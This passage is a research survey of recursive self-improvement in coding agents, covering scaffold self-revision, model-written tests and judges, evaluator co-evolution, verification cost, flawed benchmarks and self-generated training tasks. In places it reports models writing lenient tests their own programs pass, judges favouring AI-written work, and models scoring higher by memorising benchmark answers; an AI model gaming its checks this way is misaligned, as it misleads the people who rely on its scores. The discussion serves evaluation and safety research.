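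*From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (Qiyu Zhang, 2026) followed a pipeline of coding agents across six repositories for 20 days. The agents wrote rules after failures and proposed changes to the pipeline's scripts, and one person approved or rejected each proposal. Proposals per completed task rose from 0.40 in the first project to 1.50 in the last, so the improvements did not reduce the demand for human review.

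### New tasks and other models

The table shows how far each system's gains carried over to tasks and models not used in the original search. Figures are percentages of tasks solved, except for AIDE²'s grade.

| System | Main measure | New tasks | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified: 20.0 to 50.0 | Polyglot: 14.2 to 28.9 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 19.0 to 59.5; o3-mini: 23.0 to 33.0 |
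| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified: 53.2 to 61.4 | Unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks: 34.8 to 40.1 | GPT-5: 48.8 on the unseen tasks, with no starting figure |
| AIDE² | Private grade: 0.703 to 0.778 | Gains on all four outside benchmarks | No test in the main results |
| ELITE | SWE-bench Pro: 60.0 to 85.6 | SWE-bench Verified: 64.0 to 73.3; Polyglot: 64.0 to 69.3 | Ahead of both Gödel machines after a move to Qwen-3.7-Plus |
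| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2026 re-run | SWE-bench Pro: 60.0 to 86.7 | SWE-bench Verified: 64.0 to 63.3; Polyglot: 64.0 to 62.7 | Behind ELITE on Qwen-3.7-Plus |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 2026 re-run | SWE-bench Pro: 60.0 to 88.3 | SWE-bench Verified: 64.0 to 65.3; Polyglot: 64.0 to 64.7 | Behind ELITE on Qwen-3.7-Plus |

AIDE²'s final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on all four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search.

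The re-runs by Ren and colleagues conflict with the original Gödel machine papers, in which gains carried over to new tasks. The re-runs used a newer model, which may explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already solved 64% of the Polyglot tasks with the starting scaffold, while the original Darwin experiment began at 14.2%. Better editing tools may help an older model on all benchmarks but a newer one only on some.

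The search may also overfit, finding changes that suit only the tasks used for selection. Overfitting can't explain most of the gain on SWE-bench Pro, because ELITE gained almost as much there without seeing any scores. But it could explain why ELITE's agents did better elsewhere. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) reports the same pattern in a method designed to limit overfitting, with gains of up to 14.1 points on the tasks used for selection and at most 4.7 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

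### From a better agent to a better improver

Loop gain depends on whether a better agent also makes better improvements. According to *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), an evaluation of recursive self-improvement tests whether revising the procedure that updates an agent improves later updates.

By this standard, the main AIDE² run does not test recursion, because Weco's human-designed production agent wrote all seven accepted rewrites. The research agent improved, but it was never used to improve research agents.

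Srikanth and colleagues tested that handover separately. They took the research agent from step 47, after five accepted rewrites, and put it in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps. For comparison, they did the same with the production agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. They also did not put the original research agent in charge, so the test can't show whether the five rewrites made it better at improving agents.

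The Darwin Gödel Machine provides more favourable evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent, rather than its descendants, made all the edits. Its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that better agents made better edits. But the weak correlations that Wang and colleagues found suggest that a benchmark score is a poor guide to which agents make better edits.

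Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change one part of the improvement procedure, the human-written step that turns test logs into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the machine so that agents can rewrite this step too. Flex-RSI, a benchmark of visual and robotics tasks, measures such systems over repeated rounds. An executor does the tasks, and an improver may revise both the executor and its own procedures for later use. According to *Vision in the Era of Agents*, evidence of recursion requires tracing a revised procedure to a later update that the system kept.

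### Where self-revision levels off

In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues analysed afterwards, the first accepted update raised success on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four added 5 points in total. Six of the seven separate fixes behind the first update each raised success to at least 76.7% on their own. The starting agent apparently had faults that many different edits could reduce, and most of the gain came before any accepted change could have improved the editing.

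Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a general argument for why such gains shrink. If quality can't exceed a ceiling B, and each round t adds a gain η_t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − starting quality

An agent that starts at 60% on a benchmark can gain at most 40 points, however many rounds it runs, so its gains per round must eventually approach zero.

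The ceiling on an agent's performance depends on which changes the agent can reach. If that set stays fixed, the gains from revision level off. But an agent might enlarge the set by writing a tool, such as a script that runs tests in isolation and lets it check repairs that it couldn't check before. This would raise the ceiling without changing the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that every fixed model still has a final ceiling that no scaffold can raise. On that assumption, progress with fixed weights must eventually end, but it may not slow steadily before then. They recommend that safety audits track changes to the scaffold as well as new training.

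The argument does not show that present agents have reached such a ceiling. It depends on there being a maximum, which any benchmark score has but open-ended research may not. The accompanying data also concern agents revising ordinary code, not their own scaffolds. In one experiment, agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs. The average gain from one round to the next fell from 15.6 points to 6.8 and then 2.9 for Claude Sonnet, and from 9.7 to 3.6 and 3.3 for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of the decline is automatic, because solved tasks can't improve further and the unsolved ones are harder.

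Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. Each commit, or saved set of changes, altered about 77% as much code as the one before. The decline had the same shape in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, with each commit altering about 86% as much as the last. People also tend to make large changes first and polish them later, so the slowdown in the AI sessions doesn't show that the agents had run out of reachable changes.

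They propose an experiment that could separate the explanations but have not run it. Researchers would keep one model fixed and give it progressively richer scaffolds: no tools, then the ability to run tests, then code search, then the ability to write tools and keep them. With each scaffold, the agent would attempt the same tasks for the same number of rounds, continuing even after it solved a task. Researchers would record the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share rises as the scaffold gets richer, the new tools have extended what the model can do. If it stays flat, the tools have at most helped the model solve the same tasks sooner.

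## Experiments in which agents write tests and judge results

If an agent solves a task once in fifty attempts, the success is useful only if something can identify the attempt that worked. Likewise, a new scaffold, training task or model replaces the old one only if a verifier scores it higher, so a loop can keep only improvements that its verifier detects. Chen and colleagues describe every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. They also report that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, which is why almost every recent system in their survey relies on an external check, such as running the code.

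### How selection magnifies errors

Suppose a company gives an agent 100 programming tasks, each with a test suite. The suites reject 20% of correct programs and accept 10% of incorrect ones. The agent writes a correct program 50% of the time on 50 easy tasks and 2% of the time on 50 hard ones. It retries each task until a program passes or it runs out of attempts, and the company keeps the programs that pass.

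| Attempts allowed per task | Right programs kept | Wrong programs kept | Share of kept programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 7 | 26% |
| 10 | 49 | 36 | 42% |
| 50 | 51 | 48 | 48% |

A program that passes the tests is right 89% of the time on an easy task but only 14% of the time on a hard one. Wrong programs are so common on hard tasks that the tenth of them that pass outnumber the right ones. The agent finishes nearly all the easy tasks within ten attempts, so raising the limit from 10 to 50 adds attempts at the hard ones, which produce two more right programs and about a dozen wrong ones. If the company trained its next model on the programs that passed, nearly half the examples would be wrong.

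Rejecting a correct program does less harm here, because the agent can write another one. The harm is greater when a test rejects every correct program for the same reason, such as not using a function name that the task never mentioned.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same pattern in real models, mostly on tasks with poor unit tests. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. When wrong answers are penalized, further attempts soon bring little benefit and can do net harm. If the penalty is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero. People wrote the tests in those experiments, so the results don't show what happens when models write them.

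### When model-written tests can be trusted

A model that writes a test can get the expected result wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, work out when such tests are still good enough to choose between programs. If at least one of N programs is right, and the system picks the one that passes the most of K tests, then

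chance of picking a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)²/2)

Here α is the share of tests with a wrong expected result, and δ is how often a test passes the right program and fails a wrong one, measured on the wrong program that is hardest to catch. The formula applies only if δ is larger than α. With 16 programs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, 400 tests reduce the risk to about 0.5%. If δ is 0.2, the same guarantee takes 1,600 tests.

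The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, so that their errors tend to cancel out. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its experiment kept a generated test only when other, independently generated tests supported it, then measured the share of remaining failures caused by wrong tests. That share stayed above the 2% limit set in advance, and wrong tests kept recurring on the same problems. A model that misreads a problem once may misread it every time, in which case generating more tests repeats the mistake.

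### Training the coder and the tester together

Training could produce better tests. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write both programs and tests, using a method called CURE. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on every test. A set of trusted tests shows which programs are correct. The model earns a reward for each trusted test that a program passes. It earns a reward for a generated test only if every correct program passes it, and the reward grows with the number of wrong programs that fail it. If a correct program fails the test, the model loses reward for each wrong program that passes. A simpler rule, which only required correct programs to pass, encouraged lenient tests.

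Across five benchmarks, CURE raised the accuracy of model-written tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points, but it raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by only 5.3 points. When the model used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, the share solved rose by 9.0 points. The gains in test accuracy and first-attempt success differed most on CodeForces, the hardest of the five benchmarks, where the larger model's test accuracy rose from 20.7% to 82.3% and its first-attempt success rate rose from 7.3% to 12.1%.

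In a further experiment, a small model trained with CURE wrote the tests used to train a larger model. The larger model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. Improving the tester therefore led to a better coder in this experiment, although the tester had learned from trusted tests.

A model that writes both the programs and the tests has an incentive to write trivial tests that its own programs will pass. One remedy is to hide the program from the model when it writes the tests, but then the tests can't target that program's weaknesses. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two models with opposing rewards. The coder is rewarded when its programs pass, and the tester is rewarded when its tests are valid and the programs fail. Each test is checked against a reference solution known to be correct, which supplies the correct expected output when the tester's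 is wrong.

The smallest coder's average score rose from 51.2% to 57.0%, compared with 56.2% for training on human-written tests. For the largest coder, with seven billion parameters, the lead over human-written tests was only 0.4 points. When the tester could not read the program, the smallest coder's score on one benchmark fell from 72.7% to 68.7%. Even the largest tester was unreliable by itself, with an accuracy of 37% after training, up from 28%, so the method relied heavily on the reference solution.

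Xu and colleagues also used reference solutions, but trained one model in two stages. It first learned to write correct tests, then tests that expose errors in its own latest programs. When training started with the second stage, the model got almost no reward to learn from. Training only on programming improved the programs but barely improved the tests. Training only on tests made the tests much better for choosing between programs and had a modest effect on programming. Joint training gave the best results on both skills, probably because a stronger coder makes subtler mistakes for the tester to find.

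In *ACE* (2026), one model alternates between solving problems and writing inputs that make the solutions fail. Like the other three methods, this one uses trusted tests or solutions at some point in training. Programming contests supply many of these, but new research code usually has neither.

### Tests for real repositories

Repairs in real projects are harder to test than solutions to contest problems, because the agent has to work out what the code should do from a short bug report. If it misunderstands the report, its repair and its test can share the mistake. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, found that repeatedly asking an agent to check its own repair was nearly useless. 78% to 85% of the checks led to no change in the code.

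A more effective method ran each test on the project with and without the repair. A test that passes both times has not detected the bug, so it earns no credit. Combined with a search over different places and ways to make the repair, this method solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Simply taking eight attempts solved 46.8% and needed about twice as many steps.

Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model in two stages. First, it imitated earlier repair attempts, weighted towards the successful ones. Then it learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct repairs and for tests that caught deliberately broken versions of the code. The table shows results on 270 tasks left out of training.

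| Share of tasks, % | Before training | After imitation | After trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt is correct | 31.9 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| At least one of eight attempts is correct | 46.7 | 51.1 | 60.7 |
| The attempt selected from eight is correct | 33.5 | 38.5 | 50.5 |

Before training, the model was far more likely to produce a correct repair in eight attempts than in one, but poor selection lost nearly all of that advantage. After training, the model kept more of it. On a fixed collection of good and bad repairs, the share of repairs accepted by its tests that were correct rose from 26.8% to 41.7%, so most of the accepted repairs were still wrong. Mohsin and colleagues had studied all 270 tasks while designing the method, so these tasks are a weaker check than new ones would be.

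### Judge models

A judge model can score work that has no test to run, such as a research paper or the choice of a promising idea. Judges can be useful even for code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2024 study in which trained critic models caught more bugs than unaided people did.

But AI judges can disagree widely. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) gave papers by one AI writer to four AI reviewers, which accepted 1%, 10%, 12% and 64% of them. How successful an agent appears can therefore depend heavily on which reviewer judges it.

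That lenient reviewer also accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues call this self-preference and cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that models recognise and favour their own output. The ratio alone doesn't prove bias, because the two sets of papers may have differed in quality. If the bias is real, it can grow in a loop, because each round selects work that the judge favours, which isn't necessarily better.

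Selecting programs by a judge's scores magnifies the judge's mistakes, as it does with test suites. Xu and colleagues found that choosing programs with a reward model, a model trained to score answers, became less stable as the number of candidates grew. With more candidates, there is a greater chance that at least one is a bad program that the judge rates highly.

### The Red Queen method

Even a fixed evaluator that makes no mistakes limits an improvement loop. Once an agent has learned everything the evaluator can distinguish, better and worse versions of the agent receive the same score. The quality of the test then limits how far the agent can improve, as the doctoral student Alex Iacob explained in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 University of Cambridge account of the work.

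Iacob and colleagues at Cambridge, NVIDIA, Flower Labs and other institutions developed a method that improves the evaluator along with the agent. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to modify based on how well their descendants perform. The new method's name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

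The search alternates between periods of stability and changes of evaluator:

1. During each period, one evaluator stays fixed and scores every agent, so the scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the search creates rival evaluators and tests them on trusted examples, such as papers with known acceptance decisions or proofs that people have graded.
3. At a checkpoint, the evaluator with the best record on those examples takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
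4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and re-scores old agents only when the search needs them.

Deleting the old scores when a new evaluator takes over prevents the search from mixing two standards. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely changed after the switch. Checkpoints become rarer as the search goes on, which limits the amount of re-scoring. If each one comes after twice as many evaluations as the last, even re-scoring everything at every checkpoint adds, on average, at most two re-scorings per original evaluation.

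The trusted examples usually stay fixed, so the evaluator can change only in ways those examples support. For papers and code, Iacob and colleagues also gave new evaluators credit for rejecting work that the previous evaluator had accepted. The resulting paper reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time. It was less accurate overall than the lenient reviewer because the extra credit made it harsher on AI-written papers, as intended.

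On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the method raised the pass rate on unseen tasks to 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so a seven-point lead on the unseen ones amounts to fewer than eight tasks. The method also developed a code reviewer, which provided a second signal alongside the benchmark's own tests. On Polyglot, the method scored 71.7% against 69.9% and used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write).

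The gains looked larger for writing papers, where average acceptance rose from 21.8% to 38.8% at a similar search cost. But all the reviewers were AI systems, and one of them came from the method itself. In mathematics, the search found a better proof grader at a third of the cost of the fixed-evaluator search. The best proof writer scored 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the method's own grader on the panel, the proof writer scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08, so the apparent lead depended on that grader.

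The July account also reports a much bigger saving in one paper-reviewing experiment, where the cost of the search fell about thirteenfold while performance stayed close. The saving came from having a cheaper open model do much of the work alongside a more expensive one, not from changing the evaluator. Nic Lane, the Cambridge professor who supervised the work, called it "a narrow result".

### The cost of checking

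Even an accurate verifier can make a loop use too many tokens. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this overhead for agents that revise their own scaffolds, skills or notes while working through a series of tasks. Their "RSI tax" is the number of tokens used to produce and test updates, including discarded ones, but not the tokens used on the tasks themselves.

In three methods, verification took between 74.8% and 93.6% of this tax. The published token counts put verification at roughly 48% to 61% of all tokens, though the higher figures are sometimes misread as shares of the total. Most verification tokens went to rerunning the agent on tasks it had already done, to compare versions. In one series, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-score existing versions and 182 million to do the 89 new tasks.

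In a much simpler method, the agent revised a single short note about its failures after every four tasks, without testing whether the new note helped. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, this method matched or beat the accuracy of the other three and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. The reduction in tokens is clearer than the differences in accuracy, which often amounted to a few tasks in a single run.

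The result fits the ELITE experiment, in which a scaffold improved greatly without any task scores during the search. It doesn't show that companies should stop checking, because the agents in *The RSI Tax* had at most 89 tasks in which to recover the cost of an update, while a company can spread the cost of a better scaffold over millions. Better checking can also save work, as it did when it halved the number of steps in Mohsin and colleagues' search. And while an agent can limit the damage from a bad note by rewriting it four tasks later, the effects of a bad batch of training data may stay in the model's weights.

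### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Companies also use benchmarks as verifiers, to decide whether a new agent is better than the last. To make SWE-bench Verified reliable, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 real bug reports and keep 500 with fair descriptions and tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

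OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that models often failed. The audit found serious flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

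If those tasks were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, partly because they had seen some of the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered a parameter from the project's release notes that the task didn't mention. A model could therefore score higher by remembering more, without being better at programming.

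OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak, which is the error that selection magnifies. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found weak tests in 4.1%.

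Many of the scaffold experiments measured their gains on these two benchmarks. Comparisons between agents on the same tasks are still informative, but some of the gains may come from agents guessing what a flawed test requires. Agents can also help repair the benchmarks. OpenAI's agents ran tests and inspected failed attempts during the audit, and *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) shows how a model can search for new inputs that expose wrong programs that the official tests accept.

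FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. A maintainer may reject code that passes every test because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project, and may accept a sound fix that uses an unexpected name.

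## Experiments in which agents make training data and practice tasks

Besides tests, a coding agent can now build the other parts of a training environment, from a working copy of a repository to the instruction. This creates a feedback loop only if a better agent makes better training data and the model trained on that data becomes better at making data. Most experiments instead measure how much the trained model improves at solving tasks.

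### From a repository to a training environment

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, turned ordinary Python repositories into repair tasks in six steps.

1. Build the repository. An agent gets up to 100 steps to install the latest version and run its tests. A person then checks the installation and confirms that more than 80% of the tests pass.
2. Introduce a fault. A model rewrites a function, a script alters the code at random, or a model undoes a past change. The pipeline can also combine several small faults.
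3. Attach tests. The pipeline runs the project's own tests and keeps only faults that make at least one passing test fail. Those tests become the verifier.
4. Write the instruction. A model reads the fault, a failing test and the test output, and writes a bug report.
5. Collect attempts. A strong agent tries to repair the fault, and the pipeline keeps the traces of attempts that pass. A trace is the full record of an attempt, including every command and edit.
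6. Train. Another model learns to imitate the successful traces.

The third step removed about half of the candidate faults, leaving 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories. Building the whole set cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept at most three traces per task, because repeated easy successes made the trained model worse. Training on the remaining 5,016 traces raised Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%.

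They also trained a smaller model on equal numbers of traces from four kinds of fault.

| Source of the fault | Candidates that broke a test, % | Tasks solved after training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked to plant a bug | 56.0 | 5.7 |
| Random alteration by a script | 40.2 | 8.6 |
| Model asked to rewrite a function from its description | 35.0 | 8.8 |
| Model asked to undo a past change | 33.8 | 9.2 |

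Asking outright for a bug gave the highest yield and the least useful tasks. The other three scores are too close to rank.

The difficulty of building repositories limits how many tasks such a pipeline can produce, and better agents have clearly made more builds succeed. The agent pipeline in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) raised the success rate of builds from 16.5% to 57.2% and produced over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. It had to confirm that the intended tests ran, because a build can finish without an error and run none of them. With matched models, the specialised scaffold in *EnvAgent* (2026) got an average of 43.5 out of 54 repositories running, compared with 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Getting a repository to run is also the skill in the earlier example of reviving old repositories.

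Larger collections have brought larger gains. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used separate agents to set up the environment, create the tests and describe the problem for each task. The agents produced 100,000 verified tasks from 6 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Training on 71,498 traces raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%.

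*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) moves from repairs to whole projects. Its pipeline, RepoFactory, removes a project's code and asks an agent to rebuild it from a written specification. Attempts at such tasks are long and expensive, so the pipeline estimates a task's value without running any:

value = validity × coupling × scope

Validity is 1 if the original code passes all the tests and the starting workspace scores zero, and 0 otherwise. Coupling measures how many functions depend on one another, and scope grows with the amount of code and the number of outside libraries. An agent revises the reference code, specification and tests for up to 12 rounds to raise this value.

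RepoFactory produced 10,159 environments. Training on successful traces from 5,577 of them raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 23.8% to 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests building projects from scratch. Without the revision rounds, the trained model reached 41.3%. Revision both repairs broken tasks and enlarges easy ones, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

In both SWE-smith and RepoFactory, a stronger model supplied the traces, and the trained model never made tasks. These pipelines work well for passing skill from a strong model to a weaker one, but a company's best model has no stronger model to learn from.

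### Models that set their own tasks

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) generated practice tasks without a stronger model. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the challenger, explores a set of tools, such as the ones an online shop's customer service desk uses. It then writes an instruction, a piece of checking code, an example solution and three wrong answers. The system keeps the task only if the checking code accepts the solution and rejects all three wrong answers. This removes impossible tasks and checks that accept anything.

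Another copy, the executor, attempts the tasks and trains on its own successes. With 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts, its average success rate in four tool-use settings rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. More than half of that gain came from web browsing, while the success rate for flight booking rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. When the executor instead learned from attempts by a larger Llama model, its average reached 32.2%.

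The challenger, which makes the tasks, stayed fixed throughout, so the tasks did not adapt as the executor improved. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that a challenger that keeps learning works better than a fixed one.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) train one model both to plant bugs in real repositories and to repair them. When planting a bug, the model works out how to run the tests, then breaks the code and removes the tests that would reveal the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the bug breaks working tests and that every changed file contributes to the failure. When repairing a bug, the model receives the removed tests as its instruction and tries to fix the code. Some failed repairs are reused as new bugs for the model to fix.

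The bug-planter's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − 1.8s, if some attempts succeed and others fail

The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts and 0.1 for a bug that it repairs in half of them. The reward is −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and −1 if the bug is invalid.

The 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model that trained in the same repositories with human-written bug reports and tests. Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at repair. Training only on repair, with bugs saved from earlier self-play, helped less than training on both. Fresh bugs from an improving model may be better training data, but planting bugs also teaches skills such as finding and running tests. The experiment doesn't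 separate the two effects. Rewarding bugs for their difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding any valid bug.

### Training for several rounds

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used an agent's traces to choose its next tasks. After each round, a model summarises the agent's recurring failures and successful methods. The agent then uses these summaries to write 12,000 new repair tasks, which must pass checks in the repository. The agent's reward for each task depends on whether training on that task would change the model in the same direction as training on a trusted set of tasks.

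*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the further problem that most self-made tasks provide no training signal. In a preliminary test, the model made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 and passed every attempt on three, so for 79.4% of the bugs it had no mix of successes and failures to compare. During training, a fixed teacher model tries the bugs that the student model can't repair. The student imitates the teacher's successes, then practises by trial and error on bugs that it sometimes repairs.

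Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, ran a smaller test with better controls. A four-billion-parameter model writes short programs in Lua and predicts what each will print. Any program whose output it predicts wrongly at least once in four tries joins a growing pool, along with the correct output from the Lua interpreter. Each round trains the original model again on the whole pool, so only the data carries over from one round to the next.

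The table shows the percentage of benchmark tasks or exam questions that each model solved.

| Experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 42.6 | 46.2 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 52.0 after five rounds |
| Wei and colleagues' method, re-run on the same benchmark | 42.6 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 48.0 after five rounds |
| Liang and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | 27.7 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 31.7 | Plateau at 32.0 |
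| Schröder, fresh exam | 8.3 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 16.7 | |

The first result for Liang and colleagues comes after imitation of another model, Kimi K3.

In the Socratic-SWE run, successive gains were 3.6, 2.2, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4 points. Each gain after the first was between 33% and 91% of the one before, which is what a loop gain below 1 would produce. These ratios probably overstate the feedback, because 12,000 new tasks per round would have helped somewhat even if the task-writer had not improved.

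Xiao and colleagues attribute the plateau to their fixed pool of repositories, in which the agent runs out of new weaknesses to practise on. In the SWE-growth experiments, raising the number of source issues from 101 to 1,000 lifted the plateau only from 32.0% to 33.3%, while the score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. Model size may also matter. Over five rounds in *Tool-R0*, small models levelled off early, while a larger one was still improving.

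Re-runs of Wei and colleagues' self-play method also produced smaller gains than the original. Xiao and colleagues measured a gain of 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified after three rounds, and Liang and colleagues measured a gain of 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro. The original used a larger model and 512 processors, so the smaller gains may be due more to the re-runs' small budgets than to the method.

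### Whether better models make better data

Scores can rise over several rounds because the model trains on more data, so a test of recursion has to hold the amount of data constant. Schröder did this by training the original model once on 2,100 programs it had written itself, as many as the three-round version used. The model trained once scored 14.6%, and the three-round version scored 16.7%. About three quarters of the total gain therefore did not require a better task-writer, and Schröder considers the remaining 2.1 points inconclusive. The experiment used a small model and toy programs. The same loop showed no gain on repository tasks or with a 27-billion-parameter agent.

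Liang and colleagues compared bugs from their bug-planter before and after training. Training raised the share of bugs that the teacher repaired in all four attempts from 39.1% to 60.0%, which made the bugs better sources of demonstrations. But it also raised the share that the student always repaired from 8.7% to 24.0%, and those bugs provide no signal. Among bugs that the student sometimes repaired, the teacher did better than the student on all nine from the trained planter and on six of ten from the untrained one. The samples are small, and the results measure how difficult the bugs were, not how much a model learned from them.

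In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), an automatic filter accepted about 45% of a task-making model's proposals early in training and about 80% later. The filter checks that a task has a description and a list of distinct steps, and that it mentions only things the model encountered while exploring. The model clearly learned to write tasks that pass the filter, but the higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the tasks became more useful.

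Using a stronger model to make the data had little effect in these experiments. When Xiao and colleagues had the nine-billion-parameter agent itself summarise traces, the final score was 49.8%, compared with 51.0% when Claude Opus 4.5 did it. In the SWE-growth experiments, a teacher that solved 51.2% of SWE-bench Pro produced a student that solved 31.1%, while a teacher that solved 38.5% produced one that solved 31.7%. Both differences in the resulting scores are within the noise. If a much stronger agent makes training data that is barely better, little of its added ability will carry over to the next model through this stage.

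However, both experiments held the supply of repositories fixed, so the comparisons cover only part of the work. A stronger agent might contribute more by building repositories that a weaker one can't, or by writing new kinds of task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly finds that across methods that train a task-maker and a solver together, the tasks adapt but the environment or the method of checking stays the same.

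### Training the model and scaffold together

An improved scaffold can also produce better training data, because an agent that solves more tasks produces more successful traces. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes Recursive Harness Self-Improvement, which edits a scaffold partly to produce better traces for training later models. Training on those traces could then transfer gains from the scaffold to the later models' weights.

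Better traces don't always lead to a better model. *CoTrace* (2026) varies the traces used to train the model and the scaffold it is trained under, while keeping the search and training methods fixed. Training the model improved the result in only one of its two cases. The paper also cites a warning that a successful trace can be a poor training example if the agent kept repeating steps, saw a leaked answer or passed because of a faulty verifier.

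Other systems choose between the two kinds of update. In *SIA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 studies the attempts of an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, then either rewrites the agent's scaffold or trains its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not itself improve. According to a summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent scored 70.1% on LawBench, a benchmark of legal tasks, with both kinds of update and 50.0% with scaffold changes alone. This fits the earlier argument that a fixed model eventually limits how much scaffold changes can help.

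In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let one model either answer a task or edit selected parts of its scaffold during training, and trained it on the results of both. The eight-billion-parameter model matched a 120-billion-parameter model at classifying text, even though Claude Code had proposed the larger model's scaffold.

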